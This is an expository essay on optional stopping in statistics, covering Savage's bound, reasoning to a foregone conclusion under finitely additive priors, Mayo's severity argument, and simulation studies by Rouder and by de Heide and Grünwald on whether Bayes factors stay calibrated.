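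Ungil then proposed a third procedure, collecting no data and always concluding that the effect is zero, which would never be wrong in Stephen's simulation. Stephen called this a straw man, because a real analyst has to learn from observations. But the example shows that performance at one true value is not enough to determine which method is better. A third participant said that if the effect really is always zero, the correct prior gives zero a probability of one and no data are needed, and that with any other prior the Bayesian guarantees no longer apply.

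The simulation that fixes the effect at zero gives the error rate among studies of treatments that do nothing, which matters to a regulator worried about useless drugs. The simulation that draws the effect from the prior gives the error rate over all the studies an analyst expects to meet, if her expectations are right. Rosenbaum and Rubin's design avoids both of the complaints in the thread because the true effects vary, but the analyst's prior doesn't match their distribution. Pierre Jacob brought up their paper in the discussion, remarked that it had only 33 citations, and called misspecified models "the elephant in the room". Gelman agreed that people often ignore the issue, and said that both of his own caveats were also about misspecification.

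Stephen went further and argued that optional stopping is harmless only if the prior exactly matches the distribution of true effects, which he said never happens. The averaging argument needs an exact match to guarantee 95 per cent coverage, but a near match can come close. In Zhou and Ji's trials, an analysis prior twice as wide as the true distribution (standard deviations of 1 and 0.5) gave 94.4 per cent coverage with 1,000 looks. But when the prior was half as wide as the true distribution, coverage fell from 94.8 per cent with one look to 87.6 per cent with 1,000.

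Corey, another commenter, questioned whether a prior can match a distribution of true values. He sees a prior as expressing what someone knows about a single fixed quantity, so there need be no series of studies for it to agree with. A subjective Bayesian can say the same of Rosenbaum and Rubin's simulation. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017), another version of their paper, de Heide and Grünwald reply that even a subjective Bayesian should want to know how her conclusions would change under a different prior, and that optional stopping makes them more sensitive to the choice of prior. This matters because few people can state their own opinions precisely enough to be sure whether they would give an effect a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1.

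## Improper priors and the certainty of being misled, from 1996

In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld considered Armitage's worry from the point of view of a subjective Bayesian. They asked whether someone could design a study that she is certain, before it begins, will move her belief in a direction the designer has chosen. They showed that this is impossible if her probabilities are countably additive. Countable additivity means that, for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. The proper priors in the earlier examples all have this property, but a flat prior over the whole real line may lack it.

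### The p/q bound

Suppose she gives a hypothesis H the probability p, and an experimenter keeps sampling until her probability for H reaches q. Let A be the event that he ever succeeds. On every record where he succeeds, H has probability at least q, and adding up over those records gives

P(H and A) ≥ q · P(A).

The left side cannot exceed P(H), which is p. Therefore

P(A) ≤ p/q.

If an experimenter wants to raise a Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.8, his chance of success by her own reckoning is at most one in four, however long he samples, because her expected posterior equals her prior. If she ends at 0.8 a quarter of the time, she must end at zero the rest of the time for the average to be 0.2.

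His chance is smaller if H is false. When he gets her to 0.8, H is false at most a fifth of the time, so the probability that he succeeds and H is false is at most 0.05. Dividing by 0.8, the probability that H is false, gives 1/16. This agrees with Savage's 1/k bound, since moving from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by 16.

With a N(0,1) prior on a normal mean θ, she can still be certain that Armitage's rule will leave her at least 97.5 per cent confident of the sign of θ, but she cannot know in advance which sign. Each sign has a prior probability of one half, so the chance that she ends up this confident that θ is positive is at most 0.5/0.975, or about 51 per cent.

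### Probability without countable additivity

Bruno de Finetti and Savage both required only that a rational person's probabilities add up over finitely many events, and declined to require countable additivity. Finite additivity allows a uniform distribution over all the positive whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero but the whole set has probability one. Countable additivity rules this out, because the probability of the whole set would have to equal the sum of the individual probabilities, which is zero.

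A uniform distribution over all the positive whole numbers breaks the p/q bound. Suppose a Bayesian gives H probability one half. If H is true, a machine prints the number n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If H is false, it prints a number drawn uniformly from all the positive whole numbers. If the machine prints a 7, she becomes certain of H, because that result had probability 1/128 if H is true and zero if H is false. Any other number would have the same effect, so her probability for H is sure to rise from one half to one. Under the bound, the chance of such a rise would be at most one half.

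Her beliefs violate a condition called conglomerability. Given a set of possible results that covers every case without overlap, the condition requires that if her probability for H would be at least some value whichever result she saw, it must already be at least that value. The proof of the p/q bound fails here when it sums over records, because each number contributes zero to the probability that H is false, yet that probability is one half.

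Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld pointed out that such a person might rationally pay not to see free data. Suppose she holds a ticket worth £100 if H is false, and someone will offer her £1 for it after the machine has printed its number. If she doesn't look at the number, she will value the ticket at £50 and keep it. If she looks, she will be certain that the ticket is worthless and will sell it. By her current probabilities, looking would cost her £49, so she should pay any smaller sum to avoid it. But I. J. Good had proved in 1967 that free data never lower the expected value of a decision for someone with countably additive probabilities.

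A flat prior over the whole line can be read in the same way, as a probability distribution that gives every bounded interval probability zero. Combined with Cornfield's lump, it makes θ exactly zero with probability one half and otherwise "anywhere". Any observation she could make then has probability density zero under the alternative, so she becomes certain that θ is zero. Replacing the flat prior with a uniform one from −L to L shows how this happens. An observation three standard errors from zero favours the null by about 9 to 1 if L is 1,000, and by about 886 to 1 if L is 100,000. With any finite L she expects that, if the null is false, she will probably see an observation large enough to refute it, but in the limit no observation is large enough.

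Banning priors of this kind would give up some results in decision theory. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *What finite additivity can add to decision theory*, show that with finitely additive priors every decision problem has a minimax rule, which minimizes the worst expected loss. Every such rule is also the best response to some prior. For example, the sample average is a minimax estimate of a normal mean under squared error, but no countably additive prior on the line produces it exactly. Goldstein (2001), in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, treats reasoning to a foregone conclusion as one of the seeming paradoxes of finite additivity.

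Under a flat prior without the lump, Armitage's example is not a foregone conclusion of this kind. A uniform prior from −1,000 to 1,000 puts only half a per cent of its probability within five standard deviations of zero, and outside that range a study nearly always stops at the first observation, with ordinary coverage. Even if every interval inside the range missed, the Bayesian's overall coverage would be about 94.5 per cent. Mayo's post *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (2025) describes the example as one in which a Bayesian with a uniform prior is sure to give a true null hypothesis a low posterior probability. But that prior gives zero itself no probability, so the posterior probability that becomes small is that of θ lying on the far side of zero from the estimate. Only someone who knows that θ is zero can be certain that the Bayesian will be misled.

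### Investigators and onlookers

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's companion paper, *When Several Bayesians Agree That There Will Be No Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, is about onlookers who accept the investigator's statistical model but hold different priors. It covers one-sided and two-sided hypotheses about a normal mean.

If the investigator and the onlooker both have normal priors, neither can be certain that the investigator will reach a chosen conclusion about the sign of θ. The two priors assign probability zero to the same sets of means, so an outcome that is less than certain under one is less than certain under the other. This is no longer true if the onlooker gives θ = 0 a positive probability and the investigator does not. An experimenter who samples until the investigator is 97.5 per cent sure that θ is positive will succeed with probability one if θ is zero. An onlooker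 who gives zero a probability of 0.3 therefore thinks there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the investigator will be misled.

The 1/k bound protects an investigator who uses the lump against false rejection, but she can still come to favour zero when it is false. Suppose θ is 0.01, and she starts with even odds between zero and a N(0,1) alternative. After 1,000 observations, there is an 87 per cent chance that she gives zero a probability above 0.9. Optional stopping does not cause this, because the sample size is fixed, although an experimenter free to stop whenever he liked would have an even better chance of misleading her. She had little reason to expect this result from her own prior, because less than 1 per cent of the alternative's probability lies within 0.01 of zero. An onlooker who expects effects of about 0.01 would have foreseen it.

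### Mayo on how easily a method errs

Mayo (2012), in *StatSci and PhilSci*, argues that ignoring the stopping rule means ignoring how easily a method could have gone wrong. In her account, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. Armitage's experimenter is certain to find an interval that excludes zero, so finding one is not a test. In passages from her 1996 book reprinted in *Lucien Le Cam* (2013), she adds that severity can separate hypotheses that fit the same data equally well, while a likelihood ratio, in her view, measures only fit.

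She also rejects the charge that using error probabilities makes the experimenter's private intentions part of the evidence. The experimenter's intentions also determine the sample size and the choice of test, yet nobody concludes that taking account of the sample size is subjective.

Berger and Wolpert had tried to show that Mayo's approach leads to absurdity. Suppose a researcher plans 100 observations, gets a p-value of 0.02, and then admits that he might have continued after a disappointing result if he had won another grant. They argue that a frequentist has to adjust the p-value for observations the researcher never made and for his chances of getting the grant. Mayo replies in *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (QRPs are questionable research practices) that the p-value is still 0.02. The researcher carried out the test he planned, although his admission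 may justify closer auditing in future.

A commenter there objected that a p-value always depends on what the researcher would have done with different data. This is a difficulty for Mayo. A researcher who would certainly have gone on to 200 observations and tested again at the 5 per cent level, had the result at 100 not been significant, would reject a true hypothesis about 8 per cent of the time. For a colleague who would have stopped at 100 regardless, the rate is 5 per cent. Mayo adds up the chances of error only as far as the point where the study stopped, which gives both of them 0.02. Her assessment of a finished result therefore misses some differences in how often the researchers' methods would err.

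### Bayesian answers

Backe (1999), in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, accepts that the stopping rule does not affect the statistical analysis but thinks a Bayesian should still want to know it. Before an experiment, a Bayesian can ask how well the procedure is likely to distinguish between the hypotheses, and some forms of optional stopping do this so badly that Bayesians and frequentists should both refuse to use them. Fletcher replies that this does not help someone interpreting a finished experiment.

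Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, showed in 2003 that the stopping rule can matter to a Bayesian, depending on how they measure confirmation, the degree to which data support a hypothesis. The stopping rule has no effect on a measure that depends only on the hypothesis's prior and posterior probabilities, but philosophers have proposed other measures. One is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true minus their probability if it is false. For the record of 7 heads and 3 tails, comparing a coin with θ = 0.7 to a fair coin, this difference is 0.150 if the plan was to flip ten times and 0.045 if the plan was to stop at the third tail.

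This makes the design relevant, but hardly in the way Mayo wants. The two figures differ only by the factors of 120 and 36. If the experimenter reports the exact sequence of flips, the difference is about 0.00125 under both plans. The full record also has the same probability under Armitage's rule as in a fixed sample, so this measure gives the same answer with or without optional stopping. It depends on how much detail the report contains, not on how easily the experiment could mislead.

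Sprenger (2009), in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*, distinguishes more sharply between designing an experiment and evaluating its evidence. He argues that the stopping rule matters to everyone before the experiment, because it affects cost and the chance of error, but should not affect the evidential value of the data once they are in. The result of Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld concerns the design stage, when a Bayesian can expect that an experiment designed to stop only at a high posterior probability has a substantial chance of never stopping.

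For the second stage, Sprenger asks what kind of evidence scientists can safely communicate to each other. His example is an experimenter who planned and ran 46 trials and got 29 successes. Her p-value against a success rate of one half is 0.052, just above the usual threshold. If she pretends she was sampling until the seventeenth failure, it becomes 0.036, and she can publish. She has altered no data, and repeating the experiment would not expose the lie. A likelihood ratio would be the same under either stopping rule. Sprenger considers making researchers declare their stopping rules in advance, but thinks no declaration could cover every technical failure or shortage of funds.

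A public declaration would still have caught this experimenter, whose trial ended exactly as planned. Likelihood ratios are immune only to lies about the stopping rule, and Armitage's experimenter does not need to lie. He can announce his rule to a flat-prior Bayesian and still get the interval he wants.

Sprenger also argues that frequentists who take account of the stopping rule reason incoherently. Suppose a reader learns of the 29 successes but not the rule, and thinks the two rules equally likely. If he learns the rule before deciding, he will accept the hypothesis of no effect under the fixed sample and reject it under the other rule, so he has an even chance of being wrong whether or not the hypothesis is true. He would do better to accept the hypothesis without asking if it is true, and to reject it without asking if it is false. Sprenger concludes that nobody can justify asking about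 the rule without some prior opinion on the hypothesis.

The mathematics is correct, but the objection is weak. Always accepting a hypothesis is the best policy when the hypothesis is true, so the same comparison would count equally against any procedure that sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects. A frequentist recommends her procedure because it limits both kinds of error over all the data that might arise. Sprenger's comparison holds the data fixed, so it leaves out those error rates. He acknowledges that a frequentist could defend waiting as the more cautious choice.

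### Fletcher's requirement of reliability

Fletcher tries to state Mayo's complaint without frequentist concepts. He calls an experiment confirmationally unreliable for a hypothesis if it has a high probability of confirming that hypothesis when another one is true. A Bayesian can calculate this probability as easily as a frequentist. The results of 1996 exclude only the extreme case, in which the probability is one. Fletcher agrees with Mayo and Michael Kruse, who wrote in 2001 that the main problem is a high chance of error that isn't reflected in how the data are interpreted.

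His example has two hypotheses, that 50 per cent of a population of fruit flies have white eyes and that 60 per cent do. The experimenter catches flies until the data favour 60 per cent, even slightly, or he has caught seven. The figures below are the probabilities that the data end up favouring 60 per cent.

| Design | If the truth is 50 per cent | If the truth is 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One fly | 50% | 60% |
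| Seven flies | 50% | 71% |
| Stop when the data favour 60 per cent, or at seven flies | 73% | 85% |

Fletcher offers two conditions that a measure of confirmation might have to meet. The stronger one is that an experiment must reach some minimum reliability before its results can confirm anything. The optional stopping design fails if the minimum is one half, because when the truth is 50 per cent it avoids favouring the wrong hypothesis only 27 per cent of the time. The weaker condition is that identical data should not confirm a hypothesis equally if they come from experiments with very different reliabilities. If the first fly has white eyes, the one-fly design and the optional stopping design both end there with the same likelihood ratio. But when the truth is 60 per cent, the one-fly design favours the true hypothesis 60 per cent of the time and the optional stopping design does so 85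 per cent of the time. Fletcher gives no formula for the minimum reliability or the largest acceptable difference in reliability, and says both depend on context.

The evidence in this example is often misleading, but only weakly. When the experimenter succeeds in misleading, the likelihood ratio in favour of 60 per cent is never more than 1.2, which raises a prior probability of 50 per cent to about 55 per cent. When he fails, the data favour the truth more strongly, by nearly 2 to 1 on average. A Bayesian who reports the size of the ratio as well as its direction therefore conceals little. Fletcher needs a different case to show that an unreliable experiment can strongly confirm a hypothesis, because Savage's bound makes strong misleading evidence rare between two fixed hypotheses.

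Fletcher also answers two attempts to explain the problem away. The philosopher Katie Steele suggested in 2013 that the stopping rule seems relevant only because it gives a clue to what the experimenter already believed. Fletcher replies that this would make the rule informative, and the stopping rule principle never covered informative rules. As Mayo and Kruse observed, the clue can also suggest opposite beliefs.

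The other argument comes from Berger and Wolpert. Suppose the laboratory tosses a coin to choose between the two coin-flipping plans, then records a particular sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails that either plan could have produced. A statistician who wants an unbiased estimate reports 7/10 under one plan and 7/9 under the other. Reporting the average, 0.739, in both cases would lower her expected squared error on that record by 0.0015 whatever the true θ, so she is certain to do worse in expectation by letting the stopping rule affect her estimate.

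Fletcher answers that she should not treat an experiment chosen by a coin toss as equivalent to the same experiment done alone, since the reliability of the mixture is the average of the two experiments' reliabilities. She can then report 0.739 after the toss, and 7/10 or 7/9 if there was no toss. This is consistent, but it requires rejecting conditionality, as Birnbaum's theorem already required of frequentists.

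### Whose prior?

If Bayesians restrict the stopping rule principle to proper, countably additive priors, they can answer part of Mayo's objection. Mayo accuses Savage of changing the subject because he replied to Armitage with an example that has only two hypotheses, both fixed in advance. She is right about his example, but the 1/k bound covers any proper prior on the alternative, and it limits a frequentist error rate. Even if a drug company chose a prior to suit itself, the bound would still protect a regulator who suspected that the drug did nothing, provided the company fixed the prior before seeing the data.

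For intervals, for the sign of an effect and for evidence in favour of a null, the guarantee is only an average over the analyst's prior. How much it is worth to a reader depends on how far the reader's prior differs from hers. Suppose the reader's density is never more than c times the analyst's at any value of θ. Any event then has at most c times the probability for the reader that it has for the analyst, so

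P_reader(the analyst ever reaches q) ≤ c · p/q.

If the analyst's prior is N(0,1) and the reader's is a normal distribution half as wide, c is 2. The analyst thinks there is at most a 5 per cent chance that an experimenter will raise her probability for a false hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.8, while the reader can be sure only that the chance is at most 10 per cent. If the reader's prior is a tenth as wide, the limit is 50 per cent. If the reader puts a lump of probability on a value to which the analyst gives none, as the onlooker does in Armitage's example, there is no finite c and the result sets no limit on the chance.

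Fletcher's stronger condition requires more than this because it applies to particular values of θ rather than to averages. The investigator with a lump at zero has a proper prior, but she still has an 87 per cent chance of becoming confident in the wrong value when θ is 0.01. She can answer that such cases are rare or that the error is too small to matter, but both answers depend on her own view of which effects are likely and which are important.

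Requiring a proper prior also excludes little. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1,000 is proper and countably additive, so nobody who holds it can expect to reason to a foregone conclusion. But in a study of ordinary size, it gives almost the same intervals as a flat prior. For a reader whose own prior is N(0,1), c is 1,000 and the bound gives no protection.

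## Simulations of Bayes factors in psychology, 2013–2022

In the early 2010s many psychologists lost confidence in their field's published findings, and optional stopping was one of the suspected causes. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, cite a 2012 survey in which 58 per cent of researchers admitted collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant, and 22 per cent admitted stopping early because they had found what they were looking for. Advocates of Bayes factors proposed them as a remedy, often quoting Edwards, Lindman and Savage's line about collecting data until a point is proved. Critics tested that advice with simulations, and its defenders responded with their own.

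### Simulated researchers who stop when they like

Erica Yu, Amber Sprenger, Rick Thomas and Michael Dougherty began by building an online game in which 314 researchers ran simulated experiments on a limited budget, hoping to win promotion. Players could fix a sample size or follow the p-value as the data arrived, and they did the latter in half of their choices. Only 15 per cent kept to a fixed sample size throughout, although 42 per cent said they did so in their own research.

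The team then simulated experiments that compared two groups, starting with ten observations in each and stopping at various p-values or Bayes factors. Each stopping rule produced a different distribution of Bayes factors. If a researcher stops as soon as the evidence reaches 5 to 1 in either direction, for example, every study that ends early has a Bayes factor at least that strong. Yu and colleagues concluded that Bayes factors computed from such data are "not interpretable". They added that a researcher's intentions matter even when he never acts on them. A researcher who reaches 100 observations per group only because his data never crossed a threshold has a different distribution of Bayes factors from one who planned 100 from the start.

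That last claim is true of a collection of studies, but it does not show that any one study has the wrong Bayes factor. The collection no longer includes the studies with clear early results, and the remaining studies have the same likelihoods as they would under a fixed plan.

Sanborn and Hills accepted that the stopping rule does not alter what a Bayes factor means, but asked how often an experimenter could get the result he wanted. They looked at cases where Savage's 1/k bound does not apply. The bound limits how often this can happen when one of the hypotheses is true and consists of a single value.

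In their first example, an experimenter compares a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time with one that lands heads 25 per cent of the time. The odds are the same as for Savage's urn, so he needs three more heads than tails to get past 10 to 1 in favour of the heads coin. If the coin is actually fair, the lead of heads over tails is an unbiased random walk, which eventually reaches any level, so he is certain to succeed. An experimenter who wants to favour the tails coin is also certain to succeed. Even if the coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time, which is closer to the first hypothesis, the experimenter who favours the tails coin succeeds with probability (0.45/0.55)³, or about 55 per cent.

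With between 20 and 200 flips of the fair coin, either experimenter could reach 100 to 1 more than half the time. Sanborn and Hills thought psychologists often face this situation, because participants may be split evenly between two mental strategies while the researcher compares two theories that each assume everyone uses the same strategy. They found similar results in a simulated study of forgetting in which the true curve was an equal blend of the two curves being compared.

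In their second case, the null hypothesis is false but nearly true. The experimenter compares a fair coin with one of unknown bias, using a uniform prior, and the coin actually lands heads 55 per cent of the time. With a limit of 200 flips, an experimenter who wants 10-to-1 evidence for fairness is more likely to get it than one who wants 10-to-1 evidence for bias. The Bayesian t-test, a standard test for a difference in means, behaved similarly with small effects. Some Bayesians regard such errors as harmless because the effect is too small to matter. Sanborn and Hills replied that this depends on the question, since evidence that people can predict the future would be important even if the ability worked only once in a billion trials.

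John Kruschke, who wrote a textbook on Bayesian data analysis, posted his own simulations in 2013. He flipped a simulated coin until the Bayes factor reached 3 to 1 for or against fairness, again with a uniform prior on the bias. When the coin was fair, just over 20 per cent of the runs ended in a wrong rejection, which is within Savage's bound of one third for this threshold. Most of these errors came very early, because four heads or four tails in a row are enough to reach 3.2 to 1 against fairness, and a fair coin starts with one or the other 12.5 per cent of the time. When the coin landed heads 65 per cent of the time, nearly 40 per cent of the runs ended in accepting that it was fair.

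Kruschke was more concerned that the rule biases estimates. A run that ends after four heads has a sample proportion of 1, and when he averaged the proportions over many runs with a biased coin, the average was too high. He recommended stopping when the 95 per cent credible interval is narrower than a set width, whatever values it contains. With his width of 0.08, this takes about 600 flips for a coin that is close to fair. He compared the original rule to a political pollster sampling until one candidate is ahead, which people would object to.

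He averages the raw proportion of heads, which a Bayesian would not report. After four heads in four flips, that proportion is 1, but someone who began with even odds between a fair coin and one of unknown bias would estimate the chance of heads at 0.75. That estimate is still wrong for any particular coin, but the errors in each direction balance over coins drawn from her prior.

### Rouder's simulation

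Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, replied that the critics had judged Bayesian statistics by frequentist standards. The critics had fixed a true hypothesis and looked at the distribution of Bayes factors it produced. A Bayesian instead wants to know how probable each hypothesis is, given the result obtained.

Rouder simulated 20,000 studies with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations. He calculated each study's posterior odds from even prior odds and selected the studies where the odds were about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect. If those odds were accurate, the null should have produced about 3.5 times as many of these studies as the alternative. The null produced 3,072 and the alternative produced 858, a ratio of 3.6. The ratios also matched the posterior odds at other values.

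He then let each study continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, up to a maximum of 25 observations. About 58 per cent reached 10 to 1. The odds clustered at the two thresholds, the kind of distortion that had troubled Yu and colleagues, but the stated odds still matched the observed ratios. They also matched when he replaced the single effect of 0.4 with a new effect for each study, drawn from the analysis prior, a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one.

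The match follows from the same averaging argument that guarantees coverage under a matched prior. With even prior odds, each record with posterior odds of 10 to 1 for an effect is ten times as probable under the alternative as under the null, whatever noninformative rule ended the study. The same is therefore true of all such records together. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* illustrates this with a researcher who adds small batches of data until the p-value falls below 0.05. His rule makes p-values just below 0.05 especially common, but it makes them more common under both hypotheses.

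Rouder also simulated studies that stopped when p fell below 0.05 or the sample reached 25 observations. Of the studies with no effect, 11.5 per cent became significant, more than twice the nominal rate. The posterior odds stayed accurate, and for many of these false positives they were only about 2.5 to 1 in favour of an effect.

Rouder acknowledged that both hypotheses may be wrong. In his example, the analyst compares an effect of 0.2 with an effect of −0.2 when the true effect is zero, and the experimenter stops on reaching 10 to 1 in favour of the positive effect. Within 80 observations, the experimenter was about twice as likely to reach 10 to 1 for the positive effect as for the negative one. Rouder answered that the models were so wrong that their posterior odds contained no useful information, and that analysts have to choose models worth comparing.

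This answer is fair only if the analyst can tell when her models are that bad, and sometimes she can. If Sanborn and Hills's experimenter stops with 53 heads and 50 tails, the odds favour the heads coin by 27 to 1. But in 103 flips that coin should have produced about 77 heads, and the tails coin about 26, so anyone who looked at the count would reject both. With effects of 0.2 and −0.2, the mistake is harder to detect in a sample of 80.

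Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014) wrote *Reply to Rouder (2014)* with Yu's team and accepted Rouder's main result. They called the claim that the Bayes factors were "not interpretable" an overstatement, but argued that researchers should still care how easily they can reach a chosen Bayes factor. Careers depend on publishing striking results, so if psychologists came to regard optional stopping as safe, some would look for the situations in which strong evidence is easiest to produce. They also cited a science writer who counted 75 trials that found a benefit from cognitive training and four that did not. Readers who count results this way ignore the strength of the evidence in each trial.

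They argued partly that most psychologists find frequentist statistics more familiar. Only one of the 314 researchers in Yu's study had reported using Bayesian methods. That might justify also reporting error rates, but not treating them as part of the evidence. Their argument about incentives is better because it does not depend on which statistics readers prefer. A journal that rewards 10-to-1 evidence needs to know how many such results will later fail, and Rouder's match between stated and observed odds predicts that number only when the true effects resemble the analyst's prior.

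### Three meanings of "handling" optional stopping

Some of the disagreement arose because people used the same phrase for different properties. Hendriksen and colleagues separate three of them.

The posterior odds are the same whether the researcher fixed the sample size in advance or stopped because of the data, provided the prior does not change with the stopping rule. Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage made this claim, which follows because the stopping rule cancels out of Bayes' theorem.

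Rouder tested the second property, calibration. Posterior odds are calibrated if, for example, among studies with stated odds of 10 to 1 for the alternative, the alternative is true ten times as often as the null. Lindley made the related claim in 1957 that a Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule will not make worse decisions on average. Both Lindley and Rouder averaged over effects drawn from the prior.

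The third property, a frequentist one, is that a test's false positive rate stays below the stated level, α, however the researcher decides when to stop. Edwards, Lindman and Savage relied on this property when they reassured psychologists in 1963 that a true hypothesis is hard to discredit. Savage's bound guarantees it for a null hypothesis with a single value, if the researcher rejects the null only when the Bayes factor against it reaches 1/α.

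A method can have one of these properties without the others. Armitage's flat-prior analyst gets the same posterior under any stopping rule but has no control over false positives. Nobody could run Rouder's simulation with her prior. When Rouder stopped studies based on their p-values, the Bayes factors were calibrated even though the p-values gave too many false positives.

### An unknown variance

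Rouder's simulations used priors that exactly matched how the data were generated. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald extended these simulations to the default priors psychologists use.

They first made the standard deviation σ of the observations unknown and gave it the improper prior 1/σ. They gave the mean a normal prior with the same standard deviation as the observations, which amounts to a standard normal prior on the effect size. Because σ can't be drawn from an improper prior, they chose a value for it and drew only the effects at random. The posterior odds were calibrated both with a fixed sample of ten and when studies stopped at odds of 10 to 1 in favour of an effect or at 25 observations.

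The result is the same for every true value of the unknown σ, because changing the units of measurement does not change this Bayes factor. De Heide and Grünwald call this strong calibration, in contrast to prior calibration, which requires the true values to come from the prior. Strong calibration also depends on the exact prior, and it no longer holds if 1/σ is replaced with 1/σ².

### The Cauchy prior with a fixed effect

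De Heide and Grünwald's next example was the default Bayesian t-test, which puts a Cauchy prior on the effect size. In the example, a researcher tests a new fertiliser on wheat that grows to an average of one metre with the old fertiliser. When they drew the true effects from the Cauchy prior, the odds were calibrated with or without optional stopping, as Rouder argued they would be.

De Heide and Grünwald then kept the prior but fixed the true mean at 1.3 metres in every study where the fertiliser worked. The standard deviation was one metre, so the effect size was 0.3. With ten observations fixed in advance, the stated odds were somewhat off. When studies stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or at 25 observations, the error was much larger, and the studies that stopped early had stated odds well above the correct ones. They repeated this with other true means and with effects drawn from priors other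 than the Cauchy. Calibration failed each time.

A calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the standard deviation is known to be one, the prior on the effect is standard normal, and the null and the alternative are true equally often. If a study has just reached stated odds of 10 to 1 in favour of an effect after ten observations, the average must be 0.88 or −0.88. If every real effect is 0.3, an average of 0.88 is about 8.9 times as probable with an effect as without one, but an average of −0.88 is only 0.05 times as probable. Studies of a true null are equally likely to reach either average, so the correct odds for the two results together are about 4.5 to 1.

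The next table gives the correct odds at other sample sizes. In the last column, the true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, rather than being fixed.

| Observations when the stated odds are 10 to 1 | Correct odds, true effect always 0.3 | Correct odds, true effects with SD 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
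| 20 | 9.1 to 1 | 7.9 to 1 |
| 25 | 11.8 to 1 | 9.4 to 1 |

At a given sample size, the correct odds are the same under any stopping rule. A researcher who fixes the sample at 25 and finds odds of 10 to 1 is close to the correct odds, but one who checks from the start may reach 10 to 1 after five observations, when the correct odds are less than 3 to 1. The wide prior exaggerates the odds at this small sample size because, under that prior, a large early average suggests a large effect, and such effects are rarer in the simulation than the prior implies. In 1984, Rosenbaum and Rubin found the same pattern for intervals.

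The errors in the last column, where the true effects vary around zero with a typical size of 0.3, are almost the same as when every effect is exactly 0.3. The failure of calibration therefore does not depend on the unrealistic assumption that every study has the same effect. It occurs because most true effects are smaller than the analysis prior suggests.

De Heide and Grünwald ask that the stated odds remain reasonable when the true effect is one the prior treats as plausible. In their simulations, the t-test met this standard with fixed samples but failed it with optional stopping. The standard is weaker than strong calibration, which a prior can achieve only for a parameter that both hypotheses share, and so never for the effect under study. They therefore do not claim that a better prior could pass their test at every effect size.

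### Priors that change during the study

In some default analyses, it is not even clear which prior to simulate from. De Heide and Grünwald give the example of a researcher who grows wheat in twenty pots with fertiliser doses of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, and uses regression to estimate how growth depends on dose. She uses a popular default prior for the slope, whose standard deviation, other things being equal, is proportional to

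√(n / Σx²),

where n is the number of pots and Σx² is the sum of the squared doses. This adjusts the prior to the scale of the doses and causes no difficulty if the design is fixed.

Suppose she planned forty pots, with two at each dose, but looks at the results after 23, when only the three lowest doses have a second pot. The formula makes the prior about 7 per cent wider than it was at twenty pots, and at forty pots it would return to its original width. She could use the prior for the pots she has so far or the one for the full design, and Bayes' theorem does not determine which to choose.

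With the first choice, Rouder's test is undefined, because the simulation has to draw a slope before the study begins, but the prior it should draw from isn't determined until the study stops. With the second, the simulation can run, but if someone later adds pots beyond the planned forty, the prior changes and the earlier draws came from the wrong distribution. When De Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the slope at various reasonable values, the stated odds were only slightly wrong with a fixed sample but clearly wrong under optional stopping, whichever prior the researcher used when deciding whether to stop.

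A 7 per cent change in width will rarely affect a conclusion much, so in this example the logical problem is more serious than the numerical one. The change could be larger in a study that adds its highest or lowest doses late.

Jeffreys' prior for a coin has a similar problem because its formula includes the expected number of flips. If the experimenter plans to stop after three heads in a row, the prior becomes improper.

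De Heide and Grünwald sort default priors into three types, according to how they behave in these tests. (In a 2018 preprint, de Heide and Grünwald used four.)

| Type | Priors included | Calibration when true values come from the prior | Calibration at fixed true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Special priors on some nuisance parameters, such as 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation | Impossible to simulate directly if the prior is improper | Holds at every value |
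| I | Other default priors that do not depend on the design or the data, such as the Cauchy prior on an effect | Holds | Fails, and more badly under optional stopping |
| II | Default priors that depend on the design, the stopping rule or other features of the data, such as the regression prior and Jeffreys' coin prior | Undefined under optional stopping | Fails, and more badly under optional stopping |

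Not every nuisance parameter belongs in the first row. In a study that compares success rates in two groups, the null hypothesis is that both groups have the same rate, and the value of that rate is a nuisance parameter. Calibration for every σ relies on a change of units, which has no natural equivalent for a success rate. De Heide and Grünwald know of no prior on the rate that gives calibration at every true rate, and the usual default Bayes factor for such data did not give it.

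### Would anyone bet on a default prior?

De Heide and Grünwald used de Finetti's betting standard to test whether people believe the priors they use. When the number of flips is fixed in advance, Jeffreys' prior gives a 12.8 per cent chance that the coin's probability of heads is within 0.01 of zero or one, and only a 1.3 per cent chance that it is between 0.49 and 0.51. They offered several Bayesians who were willing to use this prior a bet that would pay 11 cents in the first case and cost 100 cents in the second, and most refused it.

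The prior makes this a favourable bet, though only just. The expected gain is

0.1275 × 11 − 0.0127 × 100 ≈ 0.13 cents.

Someone who believed the prior might still turn down a bet worth an eighth of a cent, so the refusals alone do not prove much. But few people who have handled coins would claim that extreme biases are ten times as common as near-fairness, and the statisticians who recommend the prior do so for its mathematical properties.

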